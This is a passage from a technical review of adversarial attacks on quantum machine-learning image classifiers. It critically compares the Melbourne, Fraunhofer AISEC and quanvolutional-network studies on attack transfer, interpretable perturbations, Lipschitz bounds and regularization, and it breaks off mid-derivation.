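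Independent pixel noise is also an easy baseline for a classical network to withstand. If noise moves every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, the average over a patch of 10 × 10 pixels typically changes by only 0.01, because most of the noise cancels. A perturbation that brightens the whole patch changes the average by the full 0.1. If quantum attacks move whole regions together, as they appear to in the pictures, they could disturb a classical network more than noise does even if they contained nothing specific to a class. A stricter control would add the quantum perturbation made for one image to a different image, or use random blotches of the same strength. If those did as much damage, the smoothness of the perturbation would matter more than its shapes.

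### Using disagreement to detect attacks

West and colleagues propose a detector that exploits the one-way transfer. A classical network and a quantum classifier label the same image, and the system raises an alarm if the labels differ. They tested it on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 attacked ones, with a mixture of attack methods and strengths. On Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet paired with the 500-layer circuit caught 736 of the attacks and raised 227 false alarms. ResNet18 with the same circuit caught 795 and raised 234.

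Most of the false alarms probably come from the circuit's ordinary mistakes. If ConvNet labels 93.2% of clean images correctly and the circuit only 74%, they must label at least 19.2% of the images differently, which would account for most of the detector's 22.7% false-alarm rate. That rate would make the detector hard to use where attacks are rare. If one image in 100 were an attack, 10,000 images would produce about 74 correct alarms and about 2,250 false ones, so only about 3% of alarms would be correct.

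West and colleagues present the detector as a concept that needs quantum classifiers with clean accuracy close to 100%. Higher accuracy would reduce false alarms but would not help catch an attack that gives both models the same wrong label. Attacks on the circuit also fool classical networks, so some may produce matching wrong labels without being designed to. An attacker with access to both models could also compute one perturbation that raises both losses.

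### Trouser legs, sleeves and hair

To explain the one-way transfer, West and colleagues displayed the perturbations as images. At ε = 0.1, PGD attacks on ConvNet and ResNet18 produced fine-grained patterns that a person cannot interpret, while attacks on the quantum circuits produced recognizable shapes. One perturbation filled the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers, another added sleeves to a T-shirt, and a third removed the sleeves from a jumper. In the Celeb-A photographs, the attack lightened or darkened the hair. The paper's text attributes these examples to the 200-layer circuit and its captions attribute them to the 500-layer one, but a later figure shows similar shapes for the 200-layer circuit, so both apparently produce them. FGSM perturbations showed the same difference between classical and quantum models.

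These pictures show the perturbation separately from the photograph. At ε = 0.1, the attack can brighten a black gap between two trouser legs by at most a tenth of the range from black to white, so a person would still see trousers. West and colleagues acknowledge that only a stronger change would alter the true label.

They compare the shapes with the readable perturbations of adversarially trained classical networks and find it remarkable that the circuits produced them after ordinary training. They use the comparison to explain why transfer is mostly one-way. In their account, ordinary classical networks rely on fine-grained non-robust features that the circuits hardly use, so attacks on those networks have little effect on the circuits. Attacks on the circuits change parts of the image that carry meaning, and classical networks respond to these parts too.

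The evidence that the perturbations are meaningful consists of examples that the researchers interpreted by eye. They did not measure, for example, how much of each perturbation lies in broad regions rather than fine detail, or test whether people who see only the perturbation can guess the class it pushes towards. They also did not repeat the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with quantum perturbations, which would test whether these perturbations contain patterns that predict the class in clean images.

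### A proposed third category

West and colleagues propose adding a third category, "classically intractable features", to robust and non-robust features. A feature in this category may also be robust or non-robust. They expect it to withstand attacks computed on classical models in practice, because an attacker cannot use a model that has not learned the feature to work out how to change it. Only attacks computed on a quantum model would threaten it. They conclude that their circuits learned features consistent with a "classically intractable but non-robust" type, because attacks computed on another circuit fooled the circuits but attacks computed on classical networks did not.

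The category accounts for the failure of classical attacks but not so well for the success of quantum ones. If classical networks could not detect the features that a quantum attack changes, changing them should leave those networks unaffected. West and colleagues explain the success of quantum attacks by their meaningful content, such as sleeves, which a classical network can evidently detect. For both explanations to hold, an attack on a circuit must change something that classical networks also use, while an attack on ConvNet must mostly miss what the circuit uses. That is possible if ConvNet uses many features and the circuit only some of them. But the circuit's features would then be ones that ConvNet can also learn, and nothing would be classically intractable about them. (Whether the features of a circuit simulated on an ordinary computer can be intractable at all is a separate, theoretical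 problem.)

West and colleagues also describe the features inconsistently. In their results, they class the features as non-robust and attribute the transfer between circuits to shared use of them, but in their closing discussion they write of quantum models learning from "classically intractable and robust features". The 2023 review by West, Tsang and colleagues describes the attacks as targeting robust features, similar to the behaviour that explicit adversarial training would produce in a classical network. The review presents no new experiment to support this and says the origin of the behaviour needs more work. *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) still cites the benchmark for the claims that quantum classifiers may resist classical attacks and that quantum attacks can fool classical networks.

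### Adversarial training of quantum classifiers

If a circuit already learns robust features from ordinary training, adversarial training should add little. West and colleagues tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the 200-layer circuit. In each training batch, half the images were clean and half were attacked with three PGD steps. They trained separate circuits at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Attack computed on | Effect of adversarial training on the 200-layer circuit |
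|---|---|
| ConvNet | Hardly any change |
| The 200-layer circuit | Better accuracy, but not fully restored |
| The 500-layer circuit | Negligible improvement |

The strength used in adversarial training made little difference, and clean accuracy did not drop much, particularly on Fashion-MNIST. In classical networks, by contrast, training strength matters a great deal and clean accuracy usually drops. The perturbations looked much the same before and after adversarial training, which West and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary training had already given the circuits similar features.

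The improvement in the second row of the table doesn't fit this reading, because a circuit that already relied on robust features would have had little accuracy to regain. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since West and colleagues call it both significant and negligible in the same figure caption. Their description also suggests that they computed the attacks on the ordinary 200-layer circuit and then tested the retrained circuits on the attacked images. If so, these were transfer attacks, and white-box attacks computed on each retrained circuit might lower accuracy further.

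The lack of change elsewhere in the table has other possible explanations. Three PGD steps make a fairly weak training attack, and a circuit with 6,000 parameters may have little capacity to replace the features it uses. The amount of training data could matter too. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (Georgiou, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the gap between a quantum classifier's loss on attacked training images and its loss on attacked new ones. The bound has an extra term for adversarial training, which shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of training images. With amplitude encoding and pixel attacks, the term also grows at least in proportion to the number of pixels, so keeping it constant when the pixels double takes at least four times as many images. With angle encodings, the term vanishes as images get larger.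 Because this is only an upper bound, it allows for weak results with amplitude encoding but does not predict them.

Other groups have reported larger gains from adversarial training. In their review, West, Tsang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Lu, Duan and Deng in which attacks reduced a simulated classifier's accuracy on the digits 1 and 9 to zero. After adversarial training, a classifier of this kind reached near-perfect accuracy on attacked digits. West, Tsang and colleagues caution that the same method generated the training and test attacks, so the classifier might do worse against a different method.

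The most detailed results come from real hardware. In *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 20-qubit classifier to distinguish handwritten Qs from Ts. Their encoding spreads the pixels over the rotation angles of a 40-layer circuit. Estimating gradients on hardware is slow and noisy, so they used a version of FGSM that changes only the 15% of pixels with the largest average gradients.

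They measured robustness with a score based on how far the attack moves the classifier's output. Let p be the probability the classifier gives to one of the two classes, and L = ln(p/(1 − p)). The sensitivity S of an image is the change in L divided by the attack strength, and the score is the average of 1/(1 + e^S) over the images. A score of 0.5 means the attack has no effect, and a score near 0 means the output changes sharply. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.0089 to 0.330. If every image had the same sensitivity, S would have fallen from about 4.7 to 0.7.

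Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean letters to 88%, compared with 96% after ordinary training, and gave 87% on attacked letters. In a second task, which used quantum states instead of images, it raised the score from 0.105 to 0.339 with no loss of clean accuracy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues regard adversarial training as a patch against known attacks, not a general defence. Their training set contained 200 attacked examples generated in advance, which were not updated as the circuit changed.

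A later account of the same hardware experiments, *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), reports that adversarial training also raised the average lower bound on robustness. This bound is the more reassuring evidence, because it does not depend on any particular attack. For a classifier that gives probabilities p₁ and p₂ to the correct and the competing class, Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the bound

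$$R_{\text{LB}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2}\big)^2$$

No altered state closer to the original than this bound can change the predicted class. Distance is measured by infidelity, which is 0 for identical states and 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the bound is 0.2. It applies to changes in the encoded state, not directly to changes in pixels.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also looked at the gradients as images. Adversarial training changed how strongly the output depended on each pixel, but not which regions of the letter mattered to the classifier. Two circuits can therefore respond to the same regions of an image and still differ greatly in robustness, which weakens the inference from similar-looking perturbations in the Melbourne experiment.

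### Readable but not robust

The white-box results are the strongest evidence against calling the circuits' features robust. West and colleagues found that the 200-layer circuit lost accuracy rapidly under attacks computed on the circuit itself. If such an attack makes nearly every prediction wrong at a given ε, the circuit cannot be relying only on features that are robust at that ε. The Melbourne circuits showed two of the three signs that researchers associate with robust features, readable perturbations and transfer to ordinary classical networks, but they did not stay accurate under attacks computed on them.

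A feature can be readable without being robust because it belongs to the classifier, not the picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which discusses classical networks, describes a feature as the way a classifier measures information in the input, such as the sleeves in an image. Suppose the background beside a T-shirt has a brightness of 0 and a real sleeve would have 0.6. An attack at ε = 0.1 can add only a sixth of a sleeve's brightness. If that changes the classifier's answer, the classifier does respond to sleeves, but too easily. Its feature is therefore non-robust at ε = 0.1, even though a person can see what the perturbation depicts.

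*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) applies Ilyas and colleagues' definition to quantum learners, replacing the image with the input state. The paper's working hypothesis is that a model relying heavily on useful but non-robust features can be accurate on clean data and still do badly under attack. The Melbourne circuits behaved this way, though their clean accuracy was only moderate.

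In a figure caption, West and colleagues note that versions of ConvNet adversarially trained at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 kept high accuracy under attacks computed on the 200-layer circuit. The attacked images must therefore still have contained enough robust features to identify the class. The same attacks fooled ConvNet after ordinary training, so they probably worked through features that ConvNet no longer relies on after adversarial training. This fits non-robust features better than robust ones. The perturbations could still be meaningful, because one resembling a faint sleeve could mislead an ordinary network and leave a robust one unaffected.

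The circuits may still resemble the slightly robust classical networks of Aggarwal, Springer and their colleagues, which would explain why West and colleagues found recognizable shapes in the perturbations even though the circuits were vulnerable. Checking this would require comparing how the circuits' own accuracy falls at small ε with how it falls in ordinary and slightly robust classical networks of the same clean accuracy.

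### Small models as an alternative explanation

The circuits differed from the classical networks in size and accuracy, as well as in being quantum. On the greyscale images, ConvNet had well over a hundred times as many parameters as the 200-layer circuit, and ResNet18 had more than a thousand times as many. The circuits made more errors on clean images in every dataset. A model that can learn only coarse patterns may have readable gradients because it cannot represent the fine-grained patterns that a large network uses. It could then resist attacks built from those patterns, whether it is quantum or classical.

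West and colleagues see it as an advantage that the circuits come fairly close to the classical accuracies on some datasets with far fewer parameters. But this difference in size also makes it hard to attribute the perturbations to quantum computation. The study lacks a control in the form of a small classical model with similar accuracy. A linear classifier for ten classes of 28 × 28 images has 784 × 10 weights and 10 offsets, or 7,850 parameters, which is between the counts for the 200-layer and 500-layer circuits. If attacks on such a model also added sleeves to images and fooled ConvNet, the quantum circuit would not be needed to explain either result.

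Zhang, Chen and colleagues did match the sizes of quantum and classical models, though for a different purpose. On hardware, their quantum classifier had a robustness score more than 64 times that of a small classical network. They attributed the difference to noise, which weakens the response to every change in the input. They then simulated quantum and classical models without noise at ten sizes, from about 160 to 1,600 parameters. The quantum model scored higher at five sizes and lower at the other five.

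Their explanation for the hardware result is less well supported than the simulation results. They contrast the simulated quantum scores, which ranged from 0.040 to 0.105, with the 0.330 that the hardware model reached after adversarial training. After ordinary training, the hardware model scored 0.0089, below all the simulated scores. The hardware and simulated circuits also differed in size and image resolution, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of noise.

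The size-matched simulations are only indirect evidence about the Melbourne benchmark. They used re-upload encoding on 9 × 9 images of two letters and measured sensitivity to attacks on the model itself, not readability or transfer. Still, they don't support the idea that a classifier is more robust merely because it is quantum. Amplitude encoding alone can't explain the readable shapes, since Wendlinger and colleagues found scattered perturbations with the same encoding.

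## The Fraunhofer test: transfer depends on encoding and regularization

Wendlinger and colleagues at Fraunhofer AISEC tested the Melbourne claims on their own images of simple bar shapes, in which turning one class into another always means adding or removing a particular bar. The meaningful change was therefore known in advance, whereas in the Melbourne experiments someone had to judge whether a perturbation resembled a sleeve. The Fraunhofer group also compared two ways of encoding an image in a circuit, and the transfer results differed more between these encodings than between quantum and classical models.

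### Four shapes and four models

The four classes are a minus sign, a plus sign, a plus sign without its left arm (⊢) and a plus sign without its right arm (⊣). The images are greyscale and 16 × 16 pixels, with 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. They vary in rotation (up to 10 degrees), blur and bar thickness. An attacker has to add a left arm to make a ⊢ look like a plus sign, or a vertical bar to make a minus sign look like one, and a person would see changes anywhere else as noise.

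Wendlinger and colleagues trained two quantum circuits and two classical networks on these images. The parameter counts below for the amplitude-encoding circuit and the Fourier network follow from the models' designs.

| Model | Design | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload circuit | 8 qubits, 32 layers, each pixel loaded three times | 1,536 |
| Amplitude-encoding circuit | 8 qubits, 32 layers after loading the image once | 768 |
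| ConvNet | One convolutional layer with six 5 × 5 filters, then a linear layer | 1,024 |
| Fourier network | One hidden layer of 32 sine–cosine pairs | about 8,400 |

This ConvNet has about a thousandth as many parameters as the Melbourne network of the same name, and all four models reached nearly perfect accuracy on clean images. The comparison therefore avoids two weaknesses of the Melbourne benchmark, where the classical networks were far larger and more accurate than the circuits.

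### Why a re-upload circuit computes a Fourier series

The Fourier network is a classical imitation of the re-upload circuit. It uses sines and cosines because the circuit's rotation gates make its output vary as sines and cosines of the input. For example, suppose a circuit has one qubit and one rotation gate with angle wx + θ, where x is a pixel value and w and θ are a trainable weight and offset. If the qubit starts in the state 0 and the gate rotates it towards 1, the average of Z is cos(wx + θ). The weight sets the frequency, which is how quickly the output oscillates as the pixel gets brighter.

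More gates add more frequencies. Each rotation multiplies parts of the quantum state by e^(i(wx+θ)/2) and other parts by e^(−i(wx+θ)/2). The measured average contains the state twice, once as a complex conjugate, so these half-angles combine into the frequencies −w, 0 and w. If a pixel enters three gates with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the possible frequencies are k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + k₃w₃, where each k is −1, 0 or 1. With all three weights equal to 1, they are the whole numbers from −3 to 3. With unequal weights there can be 27 of them. For a whole image, the output is

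$$f(x) = \sum_{\omega\in\Omega} c_\omega\, e^{i\omega\cdot x}$$

This is a Fourier series, truncated because a finite number of gates gives a finite set of frequencies Ω. With 256 pixels entering three gates each, there can still be up to 27²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10³⁶⁶. The circuit has only 1,536 parameters, so training cannot set all their coefficients independently.

Pairing each frequency with its negative turns the series into sines and cosines. The Fourier network keeps just 32 frequencies and learns them together with their coefficients:

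$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{32} a_k\cos(w_k\cdot x) + b_k\sin(w_k\cdot x)$$

It is an ordinary neural network with sine and cosine as its activation functions. Wendlinger and colleagues call it a "middle ground" between quantum and classical models. They trained it on the images rather than on a circuit's outputs, so it represents the same type of function as the circuit but did not copy what any particular circuit had learned.

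### The missing arm and the noise around it

Wendlinger and colleagues ran PGD at ε = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on 100 images per attack. All the models lost a lot of accuracy under attacks computed on themselves, although ConvNet stayed relatively accurate at ε = 0.1, perhaps because it has so few parameters.

They then compared the perturbations for one image, a ⊢ that every model mistook for a plus sign after a PGD attack at ε = 0.1. All four perturbations contained the missing left arm. Attacks on the two classical networks stayed mostly around that arm, while attacks on the two circuits added more noise on the other side of the vertical bar. The perturbation for the amplitude-encoding circuit was the noisiest. It was scattered over the whole image and overlapped little with the change a person would make.

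This is the opposite of the Melbourne pattern, in which the classical perturbations looked like static and the quantum ones had recognisable shapes. But the finding is a judgement by eye about a single image. Wendlinger and colleagues describe the overlap only in words, although the dataset would allow a numerical comparison, such as the share of each perturbation that falls within the missing arm.

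Such pictures also call for caution because PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel that barely affects the output can move as far as one that decides the label. This conflicts with Wendlinger and colleagues' argument that an attack changes the most influential pixels the most. Scattered noise therefore shows that the direction of the harmful change varies erratically from one pixel to the next, not that a circuit relies heavily on the background. West and colleagues' attacks also used signs, so the contrast between the two studies is still informative. For the same encoding, neighbouring pixels moved together in the Melbourne pictures but mostly did not in the Fraunhofer picture.

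### Transfer between the four models

To test transfer, Wendlinger and colleagues applied each model's PGD perturbations at ε = 0.1 to the other three models. The table below summarises the results, with target models as columns.

| Source | ConvNet | Fourier network | Re-upload circuit | Amplitude-encoding circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | Own attack: accuracy stays relatively high | Transfers | Transfers | Little effect |
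| Fourier network | Transfers | Own attack: large fall | Accuracy falls by 0.5 | Little effect |
| Re-upload circuit | Transfers | Transfers, but less than in reverse | Own attack: large fall | Little effect |
| Amplitude-encoding circuit | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Own attack: large fall |

Attacks on the amplitude-encoding circuit fool none of the other models, including the other quantum circuit, and attacks on the other models have little effect on it. Attacks transfer in both directions between the re-upload circuit and the two classical networks. An attack on the Fourier network made the re-upload circuit mislabel about half the images it had previously classified correctly.

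The study has no noise control, but the last row serves as a rough one. Its scattered perturbations have the same ε as the others and did little damage to the Fourier network or the re-upload circuit. Perturbation size alone therefore doesn't explain why other attacks succeeded against those two models.

Attacks built on the classical Fourier network damaged the quantum re-upload circuit more than attacks built on the circuit damaged the network. In the Melbourne benchmark, however, the quantum attacks were the ones that transferred, so neither pattern seems to be a general property of quantum classifiers.

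Fraunhofer AISEC's *Quantum and Classical AI Security*, which summarizes the study for practitioners, concludes that quantum models were not intrinsically more robust, because attacks from classical models also transferred to them. That is true of the re-upload circuit, but the amplitude-encoding circuit resisted classical attacks, as the Melbourne circuits had.

The agreement weakens part of the Melbourne explanation. West and colleagues argued that classical attacks fail against their circuits because the circuits use more meaningful features than classical networks do. The Fraunhofer circuit also resisted classical attacks, but the perturbations computed on it were the least meaningful of the four. A circuit can therefore resist classical attacks without any sign of meaningful features, and its resistance may come more from the encoding.

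The grid contains only one circuit of each kind, so it can't show whether attacks transfer between separately trained amplitude-encoding circuits. Other experiments suggest they do. West and colleagues found that attacks on their 200-layer circuit also lowered the accuracy of their 500-layer circuit, and *Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations* (2025), which also used amplitude encoding, reports strong transfer between quantum models. If the Fraunhofer perturbations behave the same way, they would reflect something amplitude-encoding circuits share, not just a weakness in one set of weights.

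### A limit on how fast the output can change

Wendlinger and colleagues connect these results to a property that can be calculated from a model's parameters. A number L is a Lipschitz bound for a model f if, for every input x and every perturbation δ,

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

where the bars denote Euclidean length. A low bound guarantees that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the output. A high bound guarantees little, but it doesn't prove that a damaging attack exists.

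For the single-qubit circuit above, the output cos(wx + θ) has a slope of at most |w|, so |w| is a Lipschitz bound. In 2023, Julian Berberich and four co-authors derived a bound for circuits with any number of gates, which Berberich, Fellner and Holm (2025), in *The interplay of robustness and generalization in quantum machine learning*, explain. Each gate has an angle w_j·x + θ_j and a generator H_j, the matrix that determines which rotation the gate performs. The bound is

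$$L = 2\,\|\mathcal{M}\| \sum_{j=1}^{N} \|w_j\|\,\|H_j\|$$

where 𝓜 is the measurement and ‖𝓜‖ is the largest size of its possible outcomes. The formula adds up the most that each gate can contribute. Changing the input by δ changes the angle of gate j by at most ‖w_j‖‖δ‖, and this moves the state by at most ‖H_j‖ times as much. The later gates preserve lengths, so they cannot amplify the change. The factor of 2 is there because the state appears twice in the measured average. In the Fraunhofer circuit, ‖𝓜‖ is 1 and each ‖H_j‖ is ½, so the bound is simply the sum of the absolute encoding weights.

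Training can lower this bound by keeping the encoding weights small. The regularized loss adds a penalty for large weights to the ordinary loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_k), y_k\big) + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|w_j\|^2\,\|H_j\|^2$$

The penalty strength λ sets the trade-off between fitting the training data and keeping the bound low. Berberich and colleagues compare the method to ridge regression, which similarly penalises the squared coefficients of a linear model.

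The offsets θ_j do not appear in the bound, so training cannot change it if the encoding weights are fixed and only the offsets are trainable. *Quantum Patches* (2026), for example, uses a version of the formula with fixed encoding weights, so its bound depends only on the circuit's design. Amplitude encoding has no encoding weights, so Wendlinger and colleagues could regularize only the re-upload circuit. They expect amplitude-encoding circuits to have fairly low bounds because of their simple structure, but did not calculate any.

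Berberich and colleagues tested the penalty on a different problem. A four-qubit circuit received 12 consecutive values of a chaotic sequence and had to estimate the number r that governs it. They trained 50 circuits per setting on 200 sequences, added random noise to the test sequences and recorded the worst error over 100 noisy versions. Increasing λ lowered the Lipschitz bound, and under strong noise the more heavily regularized circuits made smaller errors. A moderate penalty, λ = 0.004, also cut the error on clean test sequences by about half, but larger penalties raised it again. Circuits with fixed encoding weights were less accurate than the others at low noise, but at high noise they did better than trainable circuits without a penalty. These results support the link between small weights and stability. But random noise is a much weaker test than PGD, and the experiment did not involve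 transfer.

### Bounds for the Fraunhofer models

Wendlinger and colleagues trained re-upload circuits with λ = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, each for both 20 and 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and calculated these bounds.

| Model | Bound after 20 epochs | Bound after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload circuit, λ = 0 | 73.11 | 106.33 |
| Re-upload circuit, λ = 0.1 | 18.18 | 19.77 |
| Re-upload circuit, λ = 0.2 | 13.50 | 11.83 |
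| Fourier network | 25.38 | – |
| ConvNet | 20.24 | – |

Without a penalty, the circuit's bound was about three times as large as those of the two classical networks, and longer training raised it by 45%. With a penalty of λ = 0.2, it fell below both classical bounds and no longer grew with training. If the bound is the sum of 768 absolute weights, the penalty reduced the average absolute weight after 20 epochs from about 0.095 to 0.018. Turning a pixel from black to white then changes the angle of a typical gate by about 1 degree instead of 5.5.

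Even the lowest of these bounds is too high to rule out attacks at ε = 0.1. Each gate in the Fraunhofer circuit takes a single pixel, so a perturbation of strength ε can change a measured average by at most εL. For the lowest bound, L = 11.83, this is 1.18 at ε = 0.1. The label is certain to stay the same only if the two highest averages differ by more than twice that, about 2.37, but averages between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. In the best case, the bound could rule out attacks up to ε = 0.084 for this circuit and up to ε = 0.009 for the unregularized one trained for the same 100 epochs.

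The comparison with the classical networks is also less exact than it appears in the table. A classical network's scores can grow without limit, so a network with large gaps between its scores may be safe at a bound where a circuit is vulnerable. Wendlinger and colleagues also used a less accurate method for ConvNet than for the Fourier network, because the more accurate one took too much computation. The bounds are most useful for comparing the re-upload circuits with each other.

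### What regularization did to the attacks

Regularization protected the re-upload circuits against attacks computed on the Fourier network. Without a penalty, the circuit trained for 100 epochs and the one trained for 20 differed greatly in accuracy under these attacks. Adding a penalty raised that accuracy and reduced the effect of training time.

Wendlinger and colleagues also tested transfer in the other direction, applying attacks computed on each re-upload circuit to the same Fourier network. These attacks succeeded more often as λ increased. Attacks on circuits trained for 100 epochs did less damage than attacks on those trained for 20. The circuits whose bounds were lower were thus harder to fool with classical attacks, and attacks computed on them fooled the classical network more often.

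The perturbations changed in a similar way. An attack on a minus sign should produce an hourglass-shaped perturbation, because the vertical bars in the training images tilt by up to 10 degrees either way and so cover more area at their ends than in the middle. Attacks on all the re-upload circuits produced some version of this shape. It was noisy after 20 epochs and chaotic after 100 without a regularization penalty, whereas with one it was cleaner and depended less on training time. Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that regularized circuits rely more on features that contribute to the label.

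Classical networks behave similarly. Springer and colleagues found that attacks transfer better from slightly robust source models, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found better transfer from adversarially trained models across 36 classical networks. The re-upload results fit this pattern well enough to need no explanation specific to quantum models. Large encoding weights give the circuit high frequencies, which let its output change sharply between nearly identical images. A penalty removes these frequencies and probably leaves the circuit with the broad patterns that other models also learn.

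This evidence has some gaps. The penalty came to dominate the loss during training and lowered accuracy on clean images, so the regularized circuits differ from the others in accuracy as well as in their weights. The evidence that they are more robust comes from transferred attacks and from the bounds, and neither replaces a white-box attack on the regularized circuits. Another gap is the lack of a simple control, such as drawing the missing bar by hand at a brightness of 0.1 and counting how many images each model then mislabels. If the hand-drawn bar fooled the Fourier network about as often as the attack did, the meaningful part of the perturbation would account for the transfer.

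The tutorial by Wendlinger and Tscharke also suggests that training matters a lot. It uses the same re-upload design, without a penalty, and describes the resulting perturbations as looking mostly like random noise. It trains on 200 images for four epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, 100 times the paper's rate. Such large steps may well produce large encoding weights, although the tutorial does not calculate a bound.

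The tutorial also includes a short demonstration of adversarial training, but its published code never trains on the attacked images. The tutorial adds 20 of them to the training set, trains for two more epochs and reports that the circuit now correctly labels three of four images that had fooled it. The code draws its training batches only from the first 200 images, and the attacked ones come after those, so the circuit received two more epochs of ordinary training. The old perturbations probably failed because the circuit's parameters had changed since the attack.

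### Why the studies disagree about amplitude encoding

The two studies report conflicting results on what attacks on amplitude-encoding circuits look like and whether those attacks fool classical networks. The experiments also differed in many other ways.

| | Melbourne | Fraunhofer |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Digits, clothing, vehicles, faces | Bar shapes |
| Values per image | 784 or 3,072 | 256 |
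| Classes | 10 or 2 | 4 |
| Amplitude-encoding circuit | 10 or 12 qubits, 200 to 1,000 layers | 8 qubits, 32 layers |
| Circuit's clean accuracy | 74% to 92% | Nearly 100% |
| ConvNet parameters | About 1 million | 1,024 |

Depth is an obvious possible explanation. *SoK* (2025), a critical evaluation of quantum machine learning under attack, found that the accuracy of amplitude-encoding circuits kept improving with depth, by up to 42% on MNIST. West and colleagues saw similar shapes with 200 and 500 layers but did not test a depth near 32. But a smaller register needs fewer layers. A completely general operation on 8 qubits has about 65,500 adjustable parameters, and the Fraunhofer circuit has 1.2% of that number. The 200-layer Melbourne circuit has 0.6% of the roughly one million parameters possible with 10 qubits. By this crude measure, the Fraunhofer circuit is the more flexible of the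 two, so its low layer count may not matter much.

Wendlinger and colleagues criticised the Melbourne benchmark for not examining training time and regularization. But in their own results, training time had little influence on the noise in perturbations from the amplitude-encoding circuit, which gives little reason to think that it explains the disagreement.

The Fraunhofer researchers only partly tested how the choice of images affected their results. They repeated their experiments on four classes of MNIST digits and say this succeeded, but give no accuracies under attack. They also say the perturbations were harder to interpret because every region of a digit image carries meaning. They leave larger images to future work.

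The kind of image could still explain the difference in appearance. In pictures of bar shapes, most of the image is unchanging background, and ordinary training doesn't teach the circuit how to respond when that background changes, so the gradient there may be close to random. Clothing and faces fill much more of the image, which gave the Melbourne circuits more opportunity to learn a consistent response. Training the Fraunhofer circuit on bar shapes with varied backgrounds could test this conjecture.

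The difference in transfer may instead come from the target models. A ConvNet with a million parameters can learn many weak patterns that a network with 1,024 parameters cannot, and the Melbourne attacks may have disturbed some of them. The Fraunhofer ConvNet was hard to fool even with its own attack, so it is a poor test of transfer. But the attacks on the amplitude-encoding circuit also failed against the Fourier network and the re-upload circuit, which were both vulnerable to other attacks. Neither study varied the size of the target model.

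No later study appears to have repeated either experiment with one of these differences removed. Outside image classification, *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning* (2023) reports that quantum attacks transfer well to convolutional networks, which supports the Melbourne result. A direct test would be to train amplitude-encoding circuits of 32 and 200 layers on both bar shapes and clothing, then apply the attacks to a small and a large ConvNet. The bar-shape dataset is public, and the tutorial's run with the 8-qubit re-upload circuit takes about five minutes.

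## Quanvolutional networks: transfer in both directions

A quanvolutional network runs quantum circuits over small patches of an image, then classifies the result with an ordinary classical layer. In the Melbourne and Fraunhofer experiments, one quantum circuit processed the whole image. In *RobQuNNs*, El Maouaki, Marchisio and colleagues (2024) attacked several of these hybrid networks and a classical network of the same shape, then tested each side's attacks on the other. The attacks transferred in both directions, whereas in the Melbourne benchmark they transferred only from quantum models to classical ones.

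### From patches to a prediction

A quanvolutional network divides a 28 × 28 MNIST digit into 196 patches of 2 × 2 pixels, which do not overlap, and runs the same four-qubit circuit on each patch:

1. Each pixel sets the angle by which one qubit rotates. In a companion paper, El Maouaki, Marchisio and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQuNN*, use an angle of π times the pixel value, so a black pixel leaves its qubit in the state 0 and a white one turns it to 1.
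2. A small circuit of fixed gates acts on the four qubits.
3. Measuring Z on each qubit gives four averages between −1 and 1.
4. These averages become the values of four channels at the patch's position.

The patches give 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 values, which feed a classical layer with ten outputs, one per digit. This layer's 7,850 weights and offsets are the only parameters that training changes. In the classical network, four 2 × 2 filters replace the circuit. Each computes a weighted sum of the four pixels and sets negative results to zero. These filters are fixed too, so the two networks have the same patches, number of channels and number of trained parameters.

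El Maouaki and colleagues tried five circuit layouts with different amounts of entanglement. One has no entangling gates, and one is a random circuit with a single entangling gate. The other three use two-qubit ZZ gates to link the qubits in a chain (three gates), the first qubit to each of the others (three gates), or every pair of qubits (six gates).

### What the 60% measures

El Maouaki and colleagues ran white-box attacks on each network using FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum. The quanvolutional networks lost accuracy more slowly than the classical one. The six-gate layout did best and the random circuit worst.

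They report up to 60% higher robustness than the classical network but do not define the percentage. It is probably the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, at the same attack strength. *AdvQuNN* reports the same 60% for the same kind of network. Its six-gate layout kept an accuracy above 0.6 under strong attacks, while the classical networks fell to nearly zero. For Fashion-MNIST, it reports 40%, and accuracy stayed at around 0.4.

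If this reading is right, the quanvolutional network's 60% accuracy is poor evidence of robustness. *AdvQuNN* raised ε as far as 15, and accuracy levelled off once ε passed 1, because every pixel was then fully black or fully white. At ε = 1 an attacker can turn any image into any other, including a genuine picture of a different digit, so a competent attack should bring any classifier's accuracy close to zero. The attack that left this network at 60% missed perturbations that must exist.

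The *AdvQuNN* experiments were also small, with 50 training images, 30 test images and seven runs. With 30 test images, chance can shift an accuracy of 0.6 by about 18 percentage points either way.

### How the circuit can mislead an attack

The published formulas suggest why FGSM might fail on these networks. They place the ZZ gates last, just before the measurement. A ZZ gate changes the phases of the amplitudes but not their sizes, and the average of Z depends only on the sizes. In that position, the ZZ gates have no effect on the four channels. What remains is a rotation of each qubit on its own, so each channel depends on a single pixel x:

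$$M = \cos\beta\,\cos(\pi x) - \sin\beta\,\cos\gamma\,\sin(\pi x)$$

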